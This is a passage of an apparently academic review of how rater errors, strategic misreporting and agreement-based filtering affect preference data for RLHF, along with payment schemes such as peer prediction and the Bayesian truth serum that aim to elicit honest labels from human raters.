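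Most experiments have tested random errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models on summarization and dialogue, using a larger reward model as the source of correct labels. They tested three kinds of error: labels flipped at a constant rate, labels flipped more often for closely matched responses, and errors caused by adding random noise to the reward scores. All three did similar harm at equal error rates. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong.

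These results are reassuring about careless raters, but none of the three kinds of error favours one side. Newer work shows that the effect of errors can depend heavily on which labels are wrong. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on the Anthropic-HH comparisons after flipping 30% of the labels. Flipping the pairs with the clearest winners left the reward signal largely intact, whereas flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Wu argues that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. The models were small and the data came from one source, so the size of the effect may differ with larger models or other data.

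Wu also found that a common quality measure changes little when labels are bad. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the reward model's accuracy on untouched test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a company would probably not notice. One-sided skew could be even harder to notice if the test labels share it, as in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation.

Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded preferences stayed stable under a uniform shift in how the scale was used, and that replacing labels at random did more damage. A rater who always says "much better" instead of "better" shifts the labels for all topics alike. Errors that correlate with the content of a response are more dangerous, because a reward model can learn to reward that content.

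Later training can then enlarge the error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns, which the next stage of training amplifies. This could happen with the 55% in the table, which under the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 in favour of A. RLHF normally penalizes moving away from the original model, with a strength of β (beta). In theory, the trained model's odds of choosing A over B are then the original odds multiplied by exp(gap/β). If the original model chose each side half the time, the trained model would choose A 60% of the time with β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, and 88% of the time with β = 0.1. Random flips on the same topic would not produce this effect, because the reward gap would be zero.

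The contractor's doubt about making a difference is therefore reasonable when the pool of raters is large and covers a broad range of topics. A rater who always favours A shifts the result on an evenly split topic by a tenth of a percentage point if 500 people rate it, but by five points if only ten do.

### Strategic raters in theory

A rater who understands how a company combines labels may be able to get a model they like better by misreporting. One reason, described in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), is that standard reward learning in effect ranks responses by a Borda count when raters differ in ways the training ignores. This voting rule scores each option by how it compares with all the others, and voters can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

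Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem more generally in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting. They assume that the company wants to maximize the raters' average satisfaction, and that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features of the responses. Related research on data poisoning covers adversaries who corrupt part of the training data and methods that limit the damage.

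One example has two raters and two possible responses, scored on two features that we can call brevity and warmth. The first response scores ½ on both, and the second scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, the first response has a total value of 1 and the second ¾, so the method picks the first. If the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the method picks the second. That rater's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, the other's falls from ½ to 0, and the total falls from 1 to ¾.

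Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their proof, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The method estimates how strongly each rater feels and adds up the estimates, so exaggerating gives a rater more influence. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and they didn't test it on people.

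With k raters, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by misreporting, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. For 40 raters, about the number used for InstructGPT, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

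Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights on the features, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a model that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average and the median are both 0.4. If the third rater instead claims a weight of 3, the average rises to 1.2 but the median stays at 0.4.

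The guarantee requires the company to record who gave each label and each rater to judge a wide enough variety of responses. The AI model must also be able to vary each feature of its responses independently, for example by making them warmer without making them longer. Under these conditions, the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels from each rater. The drawback is a larger estimation error, whose bound contains an extra factor of k, the number of raters, even when they all want the same thing. With 40 raters, offsetting that factor would take 1,600 times as many labels from each, although the bound may overstate the actual error.

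A later result is more favorable to ordinary RLHF. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider training that pools all the labels and ignores who gave them. If raters always pick the response they prefer, the trained model behaves on average as if it drew a rater at random for each question and followed that person's choice. This is strategyproof because each label counts as one vote, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating, and voting against their own preference only makes the outcome they dislike more likely.

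The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that estimate the strength of each rater's preferences from noisy labels, while Wojtowicz and colleagues set that estimation problem aside. The newer result also holds only if the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and if the model chooses between two responses at a time, since manipulating a Borda count takes at least three options. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

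Neither result protects against the contractor who chose the worst output. Strategyproof methods remove raters' incentive to misreport their preferences, but a rater who wants a worse model can report that preference accurately by choosing the worse response.

### Weighting raters by later outcomes

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose using outcomes that raters don't control. In their scheme, each rater reports a probability that the first response is better. The company combines the reports, trains the model, and later learns from its customers' experience which response was actually better. It then multiplies each rater's weight by

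1 − α × (average squared gap between report and outcome)

where the outcome is 1 if customers preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second, and α (alpha) sets how severe the penalty is.

Exaggeration lowers a rater's weight. A rater who believes the probability is 70% and reports it has an expected squared gap of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% to pull the result further raises the expected squared gap to 0.30. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.2, and by the end the honest rater has nearly seven times the weight of the one who exaggerates.

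The scheme can also detect a lean that measuring agreement misses. On an evenly split topic, a rater who always reports 80% for A has an expected squared gap of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for one who always reports 50%. This would not work with ordinary binary labels, because any set of yes-or-no choices is wrong half the time on such a topic.

Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is best for a rater who wants as much total weight as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the final model does. A rater who cares about one topic might accept a lower total weight in exchange for influence on that topic. The proof also assumes that raters expect customers to share their preferences. The scheme would reduce the weight of sincere raters with unusual tastes along with that of dishonest raters. The simulations used randomly generated preferences and outcomes,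 so they don't show how people would respond to the scheme or how reliably a company could learn what its customers preferred.

### Crowds with a dishonest majority

Some guarantees hold even if most raters are dishonest and working together. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. A share α of the raters are reliable (this is a different α from Hao and Duan's), and the rest can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

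The method relies on reliable raters roughly agreeing about which items are best. They should therefore form a large cluster with similar ratings. If at least 40% of raters are reliable, there can be at most two clusters of that size, because three would exceed 100%. The manager rates a small random sample of items and picks the cluster whose ratings best match their own.

The manager's own ratings are essential when honest raters are not a majority. Dishonest raters could copy the honest raters' whole pattern of ratings but shuffle the items, making the two groups look equally coherent. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that no one could then tell from the raters' ratings alone which group was honest.

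The manager's workload is modest and doesn't grow with the number of raters, but each rater's workload can be very large. Suppose a share α of the raters are reliable, and the manager wants to find a share β of the items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes on the order of 1/(βε²) ratings from the manager and 1/(βα³ε⁴) from each rater. If 80% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the top half of the items to within 0.1, that is about 200 ratings from the manager and 39,000 from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number needed from each rater can probably be reduced.

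The guarantee also requires reliable raters to make independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that working conditions shift raters' judgments together, in which case their errors would not be independent. The guarantee also defines reliability by the manager's opinion, so when the manager thinks one item is much better than another, a reliable rater must tend to agree. On a contested topic, this definition excludes honest raters who disagree with the manager as well as those who skew labels on purpose.

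## Whether agreement filters remove honest minority judgment

An agreement filter removes raters, or gives their labels less weight, when they disagree too often with other raters. It can reduce honest disagreement in two ways. Raters with minority views may lose the work or leave it, or they may stay but report what they expect others to say.

Removing raters who hold a minority view and pressuring them to hide it can produce identical data. Suppose that on some topic 70 of a company's 100 raters sincerely prefer response A in every pair, and 30 prefer response B. If the filter removes the 30, every remaining label favours A. If the 30 realize that disagreement is risky and start choosing A, every label favours A too. The company knows if it removed the 30 and can restore their labels if it kept them, but if they switched to A, it has no honest labels from them to restore.

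Some raters also leave before anyone removes them. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients can reject work without paying for it. In the survey, 36% of respondents said that the share of work a client approves influences whether they start a task. A rater whose honest labels keep getting rejected would presumably go elsewhere and not appear in any record of removals.

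### The incentive when opinion splits 70 to 30

Suppose 70% of people prefer the same response in each pair, and the company compares each rater's label with that of a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who always guesses the majority's answer matches the colleague 70% of the time. A rater who honestly agrees with the majority on 70% of pairs matches 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and one who always sides with the minority matches only 30% of the time.

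More generally, a rater who sides with the minority on a share m of the items matches with probability

0.7(1 − m) + 0.3m = 0.7 − 0.4m

At m = 0.5 this is 50%, the same as for a coin-flipper. Now suppose the company makes 100 such comparisons for each rater and removes anyone with fewer than 50 matches:

| Rater | Sides with the minority | Matches a colleague | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
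| Always guesses the majority's answer | 0% | 70% | under 0.01% |
| Honest, with typical views | 30% | 58% | 4% |
| Honest, with somewhat unusual views | 40% | 54% | 18% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| Honest, always in the minority | 100% | 30% | over 99.9% |

Under the deterrence condition, honesty is the better choice for a rater only if (q − f)L > g. For the rater in the last row, misreporting means guessing the majority's answer. The chance of removal is almost zero if this rater misreports (q) and almost 1 if they are honest (f), so the left side is about −L. If removal costs four weeks' pay (L), or $1,740 at the median wage in the union survey, the rater loses about $1,740 by being honest and nothing by guessing. They would stay honest only if honesty were worth more than that to them.

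Few raters are in the minority on everything, but the incentive also affects those who are in the minority less often. The rater in the third row can reduce the chance of removal from 18% to 4% by changing ten labels in a hundred. Even the rater with typical views can avoid an expected loss of about $75 by always guessing the majority's answer.

On Mechanical Turk, L also includes work for other clients, because many of them accept only workers with high approval rates. The median respondent in the survey by Huang and colleagues considered 98% a reasonable requirement. A worker with 2,000 approved tasks falls below 98% after 41 rejections. If a client rejected every label that differed from the majority's, a worker with typical views would reach 41 rejections after about 140 items on which raters split 70 to 30.

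The calculation assumes that raters know what the majority thinks, but they may not. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) mentions a common assumption in this field that people overestimate how many others share their opinions. A rater who wrongly believes that most people prefer B has no reason to switch to A. But companies often correct such beliefs by giving raters their agreement scores or showing them where they differed from others.

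### A test on known spammers

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues measured the selection effect on real data. They needed datasets in which many people had labelled the same items, somebody had identified the spammers (raters who didn't do the job properly), and the spammers' labels still existed. Of the 22 datasets they considered, two qualified.

The first, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. All 123 raters judged every conversation, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The second is the Mechanical Turk survey by Huang and colleagues, which had 207 respondents, 40 of them marked as spammers. The test used 16 questions from the survey, all answered on a seven-point scale.

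Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with average kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth. For each method, they removed more and more of the lowest-scoring raters and checked whether those raters were spammers. For comparison, they also removed raters at random.

Their accuracy measure is the share of raters that a method classifies correctly, by removing spammers and keeping honest raters. Most raters are honest, so removing nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by as much as removing an honest rater lowers it, so a method beats removing nobody only if it removes more spammers than honest raters.

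On the survey, no method achieved this at any cut-off. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, but CrowdTruth soon fell below the baseline. The best results came from removing only the lowest 2–4%. Since 4% of 123 raters is five people, a filter at its best setting still left at least 14 of the 19 spammers in the data.

Removing more raters also distorted the labels. The researchers measured this error as the difference, for each item, between the average label of the remaining raters and that of the non-spammers. All three methods eventually increased the error. On the survey, it changed little until the methods had removed about 5% of raters, and then grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased it much faster than the others. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of labels the most. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that removing fewer than 5% of raters works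 best.

The share of raters a filter removes matters a lot. Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer A on some topic and 30% prefer B. In the worst case, the filter removes a share r of the raters, all honest supporters of B, and the share of labels for A rises to 0.7/(1 − r). The opposite error is to keep everyone when a share r of the raters click at random.

| Share of raters (r) | Labels for A if the filter removes only supporters of B | Labels for A if nobody is removed and this share clicks at random |
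|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.7% | 69% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 68% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 66% |

If a fifth of raters click at random, keeping them shifts the result by four points, while wrongly removing a fifth who are honest shifts it by 17.5 points. Real filters remove a mixture of careless and honest raters, so the damage is usually smaller. But a company that is unsure which kind it is removing has good reason to remove few raters.

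### Spammers who agree with everyone

Most of the spammers in the two datasets resembled honest raters in both the variety of their answers and their reliability scores. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time. This made them less random than honest raters, but agreement filters are best at catching raters who are more random.

In the 70–30 example, where 70% of people answer "no" to each safety question, a spammer who always clicks "no" matches a colleague 70% of the time, more often than an honest rater with typical views does. This spammer is the rater in the first row of the table of removal chances.

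Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods clearly did better than removing no raters, and they worked best when the number of raters removed equalled the number of spammers. When the spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, kappa and CrowdTruth never did better than removing no raters. MACE identified these spammers perfectly in DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so MACE treated a spammer who always gave that answer as always right.

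Preference comparisons are less vulnerable to this if the company shuffles the responses. But a rater who always chooses the longer response without reading could still score well if most people prefer longer ones.

### How the researchers identified spam

The results depend on whom the original researchers marked as spammers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, excluded low-quality work, for example when a rater finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second criterion partly guarantees the finding that identifiable spammers vary their answers little.

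For the survey, Huang and colleagues had two people read the written answers and mark respondents who had copied the question, submitted the same text as someone else, or written something incoherent. This test is more independent of the ratings, but someone who writes a lazy answer may still give sincere ratings. The two readers may also have missed careless people who wrote acceptable answers. Both mistakes would tend to make the filters look worse than they are.

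Neither dataset consists of preference comparisons. Fleisig and colleagues considered Nvidia's *HelpSteer2*, but it doesn't identify spammers. DICES-350 is at least close to the safety evaluation that AI companies pay for. But it has 123 labels per conversation, far more than the three to five in Nvidia's later project, and reliability scores are presumably noisier when each rater shares items with only a few other raters. The exact 5% threshold may therefore not apply to preference data, but the reason for caution still applies.

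### Which raters get removed

Pandita and colleagues looked at the politics of removed raters. They calculated CrowdTruth scores for the raters in two American datasets, one of YouTube comments labelled for offensiveness and one of social media comments labelled for toxicity. They removed raters who scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Republicans removed | Democrats removed | Independents removed |
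|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 9 of 262 (3.4%) | 8 of 247 (3.2%) | 8 of 217 (3.7%) |
| Toxicity ratings | 12 of 232 (5.2%) | 3 of 352 (0.9%) | 2 of 219 (0.9%) |

The filter treated the three groups alike in the first dataset but removed far more Republicans in the second, where they made up 12 of the 17 removed raters. If politics had made no difference there, the chance of removing at least 12 Republicans would be less than one in a thousand. This probability is approximate because each batch of comments had at most five raters and their scores depended on one another.

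It is unclear whether the filter removed a Republican point of view. After the removal, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.185 to 0.307 among Republicans but only from 0.283 to 0.293 among Democrats. The removed Republicans had evidently disagreed with other Republicans too, whereas they should have agreed with them if they shared a Republican point of view. Either they were careless or their views were unusual within their party.

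Members of the same demographic group don't always agree with each other either. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measured agreement within 13 groups in DICES-350, defined by age, education, gender and race, and found values from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for all raters together. Raters agreed with members of their own group about as little as with everyone else, so an agreement filter on this data would probably remove dissenters from many groups. According to the same paper, diverse labels alone do not distinguish a minority perspective from noise.

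A company could look for bias by comparing removal rates across groups, but it would miss some cases. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that some of the polarization in labels cannot be attributed to any group of raters, known or unknown. A filter could remove many sincere raters who share only an opinion, even if it removed men and women, or young and old, at equal rates.

Such a comparison also requires accurate information about raters. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% said that questions about age would cause them to answer untruthfully, and 42% said the same about gender. Many datasets have no such information. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found that creators of argument-quality datasets only occasionally describe their raters' backgrounds, and that the creators of three datasets had excluded raters for being inconsistent with their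 colleagues.

### Whether raters change their answers

The effect on behaviour is harder to measure, because a company sees the label a rater enters but not what the rater thinks. For *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game in which the researchers knew the true answers. In each round, every player secretly received one of two kinds of candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid players according to how their claims compared with the others'.

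The payments made honesty the best choice for a player who expected everyone else to be honest. But under some payment rules, players could earn more if they all made the same claim regardless of their candy. In one of the paper's examples, honest players earn an average of $0.91 a round, while players who all make the same claim earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on the claim.

Most players coordinated when coordination paid better. When the researchers changed the payments to make identical claims unattractive, players stopped coordinating on them but still didn't become truthful. Without payment by comparison, most players consistently told the truth. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such payment schemes, concludes that this one made matters worse.

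The game made lying easier than it is in rating work. The instructions told players that they could claim either candy, and the same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds while seeing a summary of one another's claims. Raters are usually told to give their honest judgment and can't see their colleagues' labels. Still, the result shows that many people who would otherwise tell the truth will lie when their pay depends on what others report.

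In *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021), people answered a question, saw how others had supposedly answered, and could then revise. When most of the others disagreed, 30% of participants changed their answer, compared with 4% when most agreed. When nine in ten disagreed, more than half changed it. This experiment is more relevant to consensus meetings than to agreement filters, because participants saw the other answers. Some may have reasonably concluded that the others knew better.

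*Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) paid workers either to propose a description of a picture or to vote for one already proposed. As voting paid more relative to proposing, the average number of different descriptions fell from 7.8 to 1. Payment can reduce the variety of answers, but a worker who votes for someone else's description hasn't necessarily hidden an opinion.

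Studies of data workers describe pressure to please the client, which differs slightly from pressure to agree with colleagues. According to *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), managers at an Argentine outsourcing company constantly encouraged workers to think about "what the client might want". Workers on such projects were also warned that they could be banned or fired. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) argues that workers often regard the client as better informed and therefore try to judge ambiguous cases from the client's standpoint. As with gold answers, judging this way is fine for applying the client's policy but not for learning what people prefer.

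None of these studies measured whether people who rate AI outputs change their labels when a company scores them on agreement. That effect is inferred from the incentive and from related cases, and its size is unknown.

A company could measure conformity with an experiment. It would first establish, with careful raters who face no agreement threshold, that 70% of people prefer a certain response. It would then assign other raters at random to work with or without a threshold. If the raters without a threshold judge only 80% of items and flip a coin on the rest, 66% of their labels would favour the popular response. A threshold that only made raters more careful would raise this share towards 70%. A share clearly above 70% would therefore be evidence of conformity, even if the threshold also made raters work harder.

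### The case against consensus

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from seven research conferences. They object to treating raters as "noisy sensors" whose errors a statistician should clean up. In their view, much of the supposed noise shows how people with different lives see the same thing. They also describe "performative alignment", in which workers who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the client wants.

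They claim that a project can get a high agreement score only by eliminating divergent raters or labels. This is too strong, because agreement also rises when a company clarifies its instructions or chooses easier items, and neither requires anyone to hide an opinion. The review gathers themes from other people's research and doesn't estimate how often filters remove sincere raters. Its most useful figure comes from an earlier study of toxicity labels, in which changing the make-up of a hypothetical jury changed 14% of the classifications. Those changes matter a great deal to the people concerned, but the other 86% of the classifications stayed the same.

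The reviewers themselves used a kind of agreement filter. A paper advanced to the next stage if at least two of three reviewers wanted to include it, and they discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. This was sensible because they had written criteria for relevance.

People who build datasets also describe pressure to show high agreement. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 30 of them, one of whom said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions when it comes to subjective tasks". But the reviewers who decide whether to publish a dataset may ask for agreement figures and take a low figure as a sign of poor data. Researchers, like raters, therefore have an incentive to favour agreement, because a dataset with little disagreement is easier to publish. The interviewees had all worked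 on datasets meant to be fair, so they were probably more critical of standard practice than most of their colleagues.

### The case for filtering

Much disagreement is error. In the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used, manual reviewers marked 15% and 19% of raters as spammers. A company that never removed anyone for fear of losing minority views would keep paying them. Agreement may also be the only evidence it has. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) explains that researchers developed most payment schemes based on matching answers for cases where known-answer questions are unavailable or too scarce.

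Instructions can also legitimately narrow a question so that it leaves less room for sincere disagreement. DICES-350 asked raters whether a conversation incited hatred, which people can sincerely disagree about. It also asked whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or a celebrity. If the chatbot recommended a brand by name and a rater answered "no" to that question, the rater probably missed it, whatever their background.

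Scoring raters on agreement can make them more accurate when there is a right answer. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) considers a scheme that pays people when their answer matches a randomly chosen colleague's. If most people have the correct answer, the scheme can lead them to report truthfully, because the correct answer is then also the one the colleague is most likely to give.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested many kinds of incentive on Mechanical Turk workers doing content analysis. Workers did better when they were asked to think about their peers' answers and also had a financial incentive. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), a penalty for disagreement was one of the two most effective treatments. Chen's slides on the study, *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*,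 list a reward for agreement among the other treatments, so how a company presents the incentive may matter. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show what the same penalty does to sincere opinions.

The argument from right answers fails when the majority doesn't know the answer. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives the example of coded language that most raters overlook but members of the targeted minority recognize. If three raters in ten recognize a coded insult, they are the 30% in the example above, and an agreement filter penalizes them for recognizing it. Pandita and colleagues raise the same concern about recruitment. Hiring more political independents, who agreed best with everyone else, might seem efficient but could produce a pool that misses insults only a few people would notice.

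### Which tasks suit an agreement filter

Whether an agreement filter is appropriate therefore depends mostly on the task:

| Task | Likely reason for frequent dissent | Whether to remove raters for it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts, code or calculations | Error, unless the majority lacks the relevant knowledge | Usually reasonable after an expert has checked some of the disputed items |
| Applying a written policy | Carelessness, misunderstanding or a gap in the policy | Reasonable if the policy settles the disputed cases and retraining has failed |
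| Comparing helpfulness or style | Different tastes as well as carelessness | Only for the few most extreme raters, and with other evidence |
| Judging political or moral questions | Sincere disagreement as well as carelessness | No, since agreement says little about care |

One rater's queue often contains several of these tasks, and a careless rater can get a higher agreement score for the whole queue than a careful one. Suppose half the items are factual, and 95% of careful raters get each one right. The other half are value judgments that split careful raters 70 to 30. A careful rater who always takes the minority side on values agrees with a careful colleague on 90% of the factual items and 30% of the value judgments, or 60% overall. A rater with typical views who flips a coin on half of all items agrees with a careful colleague on 70% of the factual items and 54% of the value judgments,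 or 62% overall.

A company that looked only at the overall score would remove the careful rater first, even though that rater is 20 points ahead on the factual items.

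## Methods that keep honest disagreement

Scoring raters on agreement penalizes those who hold unusual views. Economists have designed payment rules that still compare raters with one another but are meant to remove this penalty. Other researchers look for errors without treating disagreement as a sign of error, or keep every rater's labels instead of settling on a single answer.

### Why paying for matches favours the expected answer

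Paying raters when their label matches a colleague's can discourage them from reporting honest disagreement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a buyer paid for agreeing will not report it.

Their numerical example also applies to chatbot responses. Suppose half of the responses are good and half are poor, and careful raters like 85% of the good ones and 45% of the poor ones. A rater who dislikes a response concludes that it is probably poor, but still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If the company pays raters when their answers match, this rater can expect to earn more by entering "like".

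### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues propose paying raters for how well their label predicts a colleague's label. The company takes the rater's label, calculates how likely each possible label from the colleague now is, and then checks what the colleague entered. In one version, the rater's score is

log(probability of the colleague's label, given the rater's label)

If the rater enters "dislike", the company gives "like" a probability of 54% and "dislike" 46%. If the rater enters "like", the probabilities are 71% and 29%. A rater who disliked the response can therefore expect these average scores:

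- "dislike" (honest): 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 = −0.69
- "like" (false): 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 = −0.75

The false label scores worse because it makes the company too confident that the colleague will like the response. The company can add a constant to all the scores so that nobody receives negative pay, and multiply them by a large enough factor to make careful reading worth the effort.

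Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, meaning no rater gains by lying as long as the others are honest. But the company must know how common good responses are and how often raters like good and bad ones, and raters must trust its figures. The rule also assumes that raters care only about their average pay. For raters who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several others and averaging the scores.

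Differences in taste complicate the calculation. If some raters prefer short answers, their dislike of a long answer is weak evidence that others will dislike it, so the company has to estimate which types of rater it has. A rater may also know something the calculation leaves out. For example, if long answers are popular but the company ignores length, a rater can gain by favouring the long answer. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report such beliefs, preferably before they see the item.

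### Paying for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose a rule that requires much less knowledge. It compares two raters on an item they share and uses their other items to estimate how often they would agree by chance. If x and y are the shares of other items on which the two raters chose the first label, the reward is

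(1 if the labels match, otherwise 0) − [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

Under this rule, raters earn on average the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. If everyone labels every response "safe", they always match, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so they earn nothing. If two raters are each right 90% of the time and the right answers are evenly balanced, they match 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and earn 0.32 on average.

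Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays raters more, although raters would earn the same amount if everyone reversed every label. They assume that each item has a true answer, that effort makes a rater more likely to find it, and that raters don't collude.

The first assumption fails for contested comparisons. When the company shuffles the responses, chance agreement is 50% for everyone, so the rule subtracts the same amount from every rater's match rate. On pairs that split people 70 to 30, the average rewards are as follows:

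| Rater | Matches a colleague | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with typical views | 58% | +0.08 |
| Guesses the majority's answer on each pair | 70% | +0.20 |
| Honest, always in the minority | 30% | −0.20 |
| Always clicks the first option | 50% | 0 |

The rule no longer rewards raters who give the same answer to everything, but it still rewards those who work out which response is more popular and choose it. An honest rater with minority views would earn less than one who clicks without reading.

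### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, deals directly with minority opinions. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's information score is

log(actual share / average predicted share)

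where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of raters choose response B, and raters had predicted 20%. Everyone who chose B earns log(0.30/0.20) = +0.41, and everyone who chose A earns log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority does better here, although B would lose under any rule that pays for matches.

Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose raters know that the share of people who prefer B is either 10% or 30%, and consider both equally likely. A rater who prefers B has some reason to think that B is popular and expects a share of 25% on average. A rater who prefers A expects about 19%. If everyone is honest, their expected information scores are:

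| Rater's real preference | Expected score for reporting A | Expected score for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.07 | +0.12 |

Both raters do better by telling the truth. The rater who prefers B still thinks most people prefer A, but expects others to underestimate B by even more.

A second score rewards accurate predictions. It is the sum, over the answers, of

actual share × log(predicted share / actual share)

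A rater who predicted 20% for B when the true share was 30% scores −0.03. In the standard version, the two kinds of score together add up to zero across all raters.

The company doesn't need to know raters' beliefs in advance, but raters must start from the same beliefs and update them rationally. The method also needs many answers to each question. With five raters, one person's answer changes the actual share by 20 percentage points, so the three to five labels per comparison in Nvidia's project would be far too few. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe a later version that works with small groups, but it pays raters the most when they all give the same answer.

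### Coordinating on an easy signal

All these rules reward honesty when the other raters are honest. If the others ignore the content of the responses, a rater usually earns nothing extra by reading carefully, so all raters ignoring the content is also an equilibrium.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that raters can easily end up in such an equilibrium because items have features that anyone can see at a glance. For example, if every rater picks the longer response, they always match. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they would earn 0.50 per item without reading the responses, more than the 0.32 that careful raters earn in the example above. Raters could arrive at this strategy without talking to one another.

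This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, because they assume that raters have only one source of information about each item. Gao and colleagues prove that when raters also have an easy signal, no rule of this kind can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward. Their result covers rules that work with as few as three raters and need no advance knowledge of how people judge. It therefore applies to the more practical successors of the original peer prediction method and the original truth serum, but not to those two methods.

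### When spot checks work better alone

A company can break such coordination by comparing some labels with a trusted expert's. It can pay for the unchecked items using a peer-comparison rule or a flat fee. Gao and colleagues prove that, for the rules they consider, a flat fee never requires more checks and can require fewer.

Suppose a match is worth $1, less 50 cents for agreement by chance. Raters and the expert are each right 90% of the time, and careful judgment costs a rater 5 cents of effort per item. On a checked item, careful work earns 32 cents on average, while picking the longer response earns nothing if length is unrelated to quality. With a flat fee for the rest, careful work pays if the company checks a share s of the items such that

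0.32s > 0.05

So it must check about 16% of them. If it uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for the unchecked items, raters who all pick the longer response earn 50 cents on each of those. For careful work to pay the group better,

0.32 − 0.05 > 0.50(1 − s)

This requires checking 46%.

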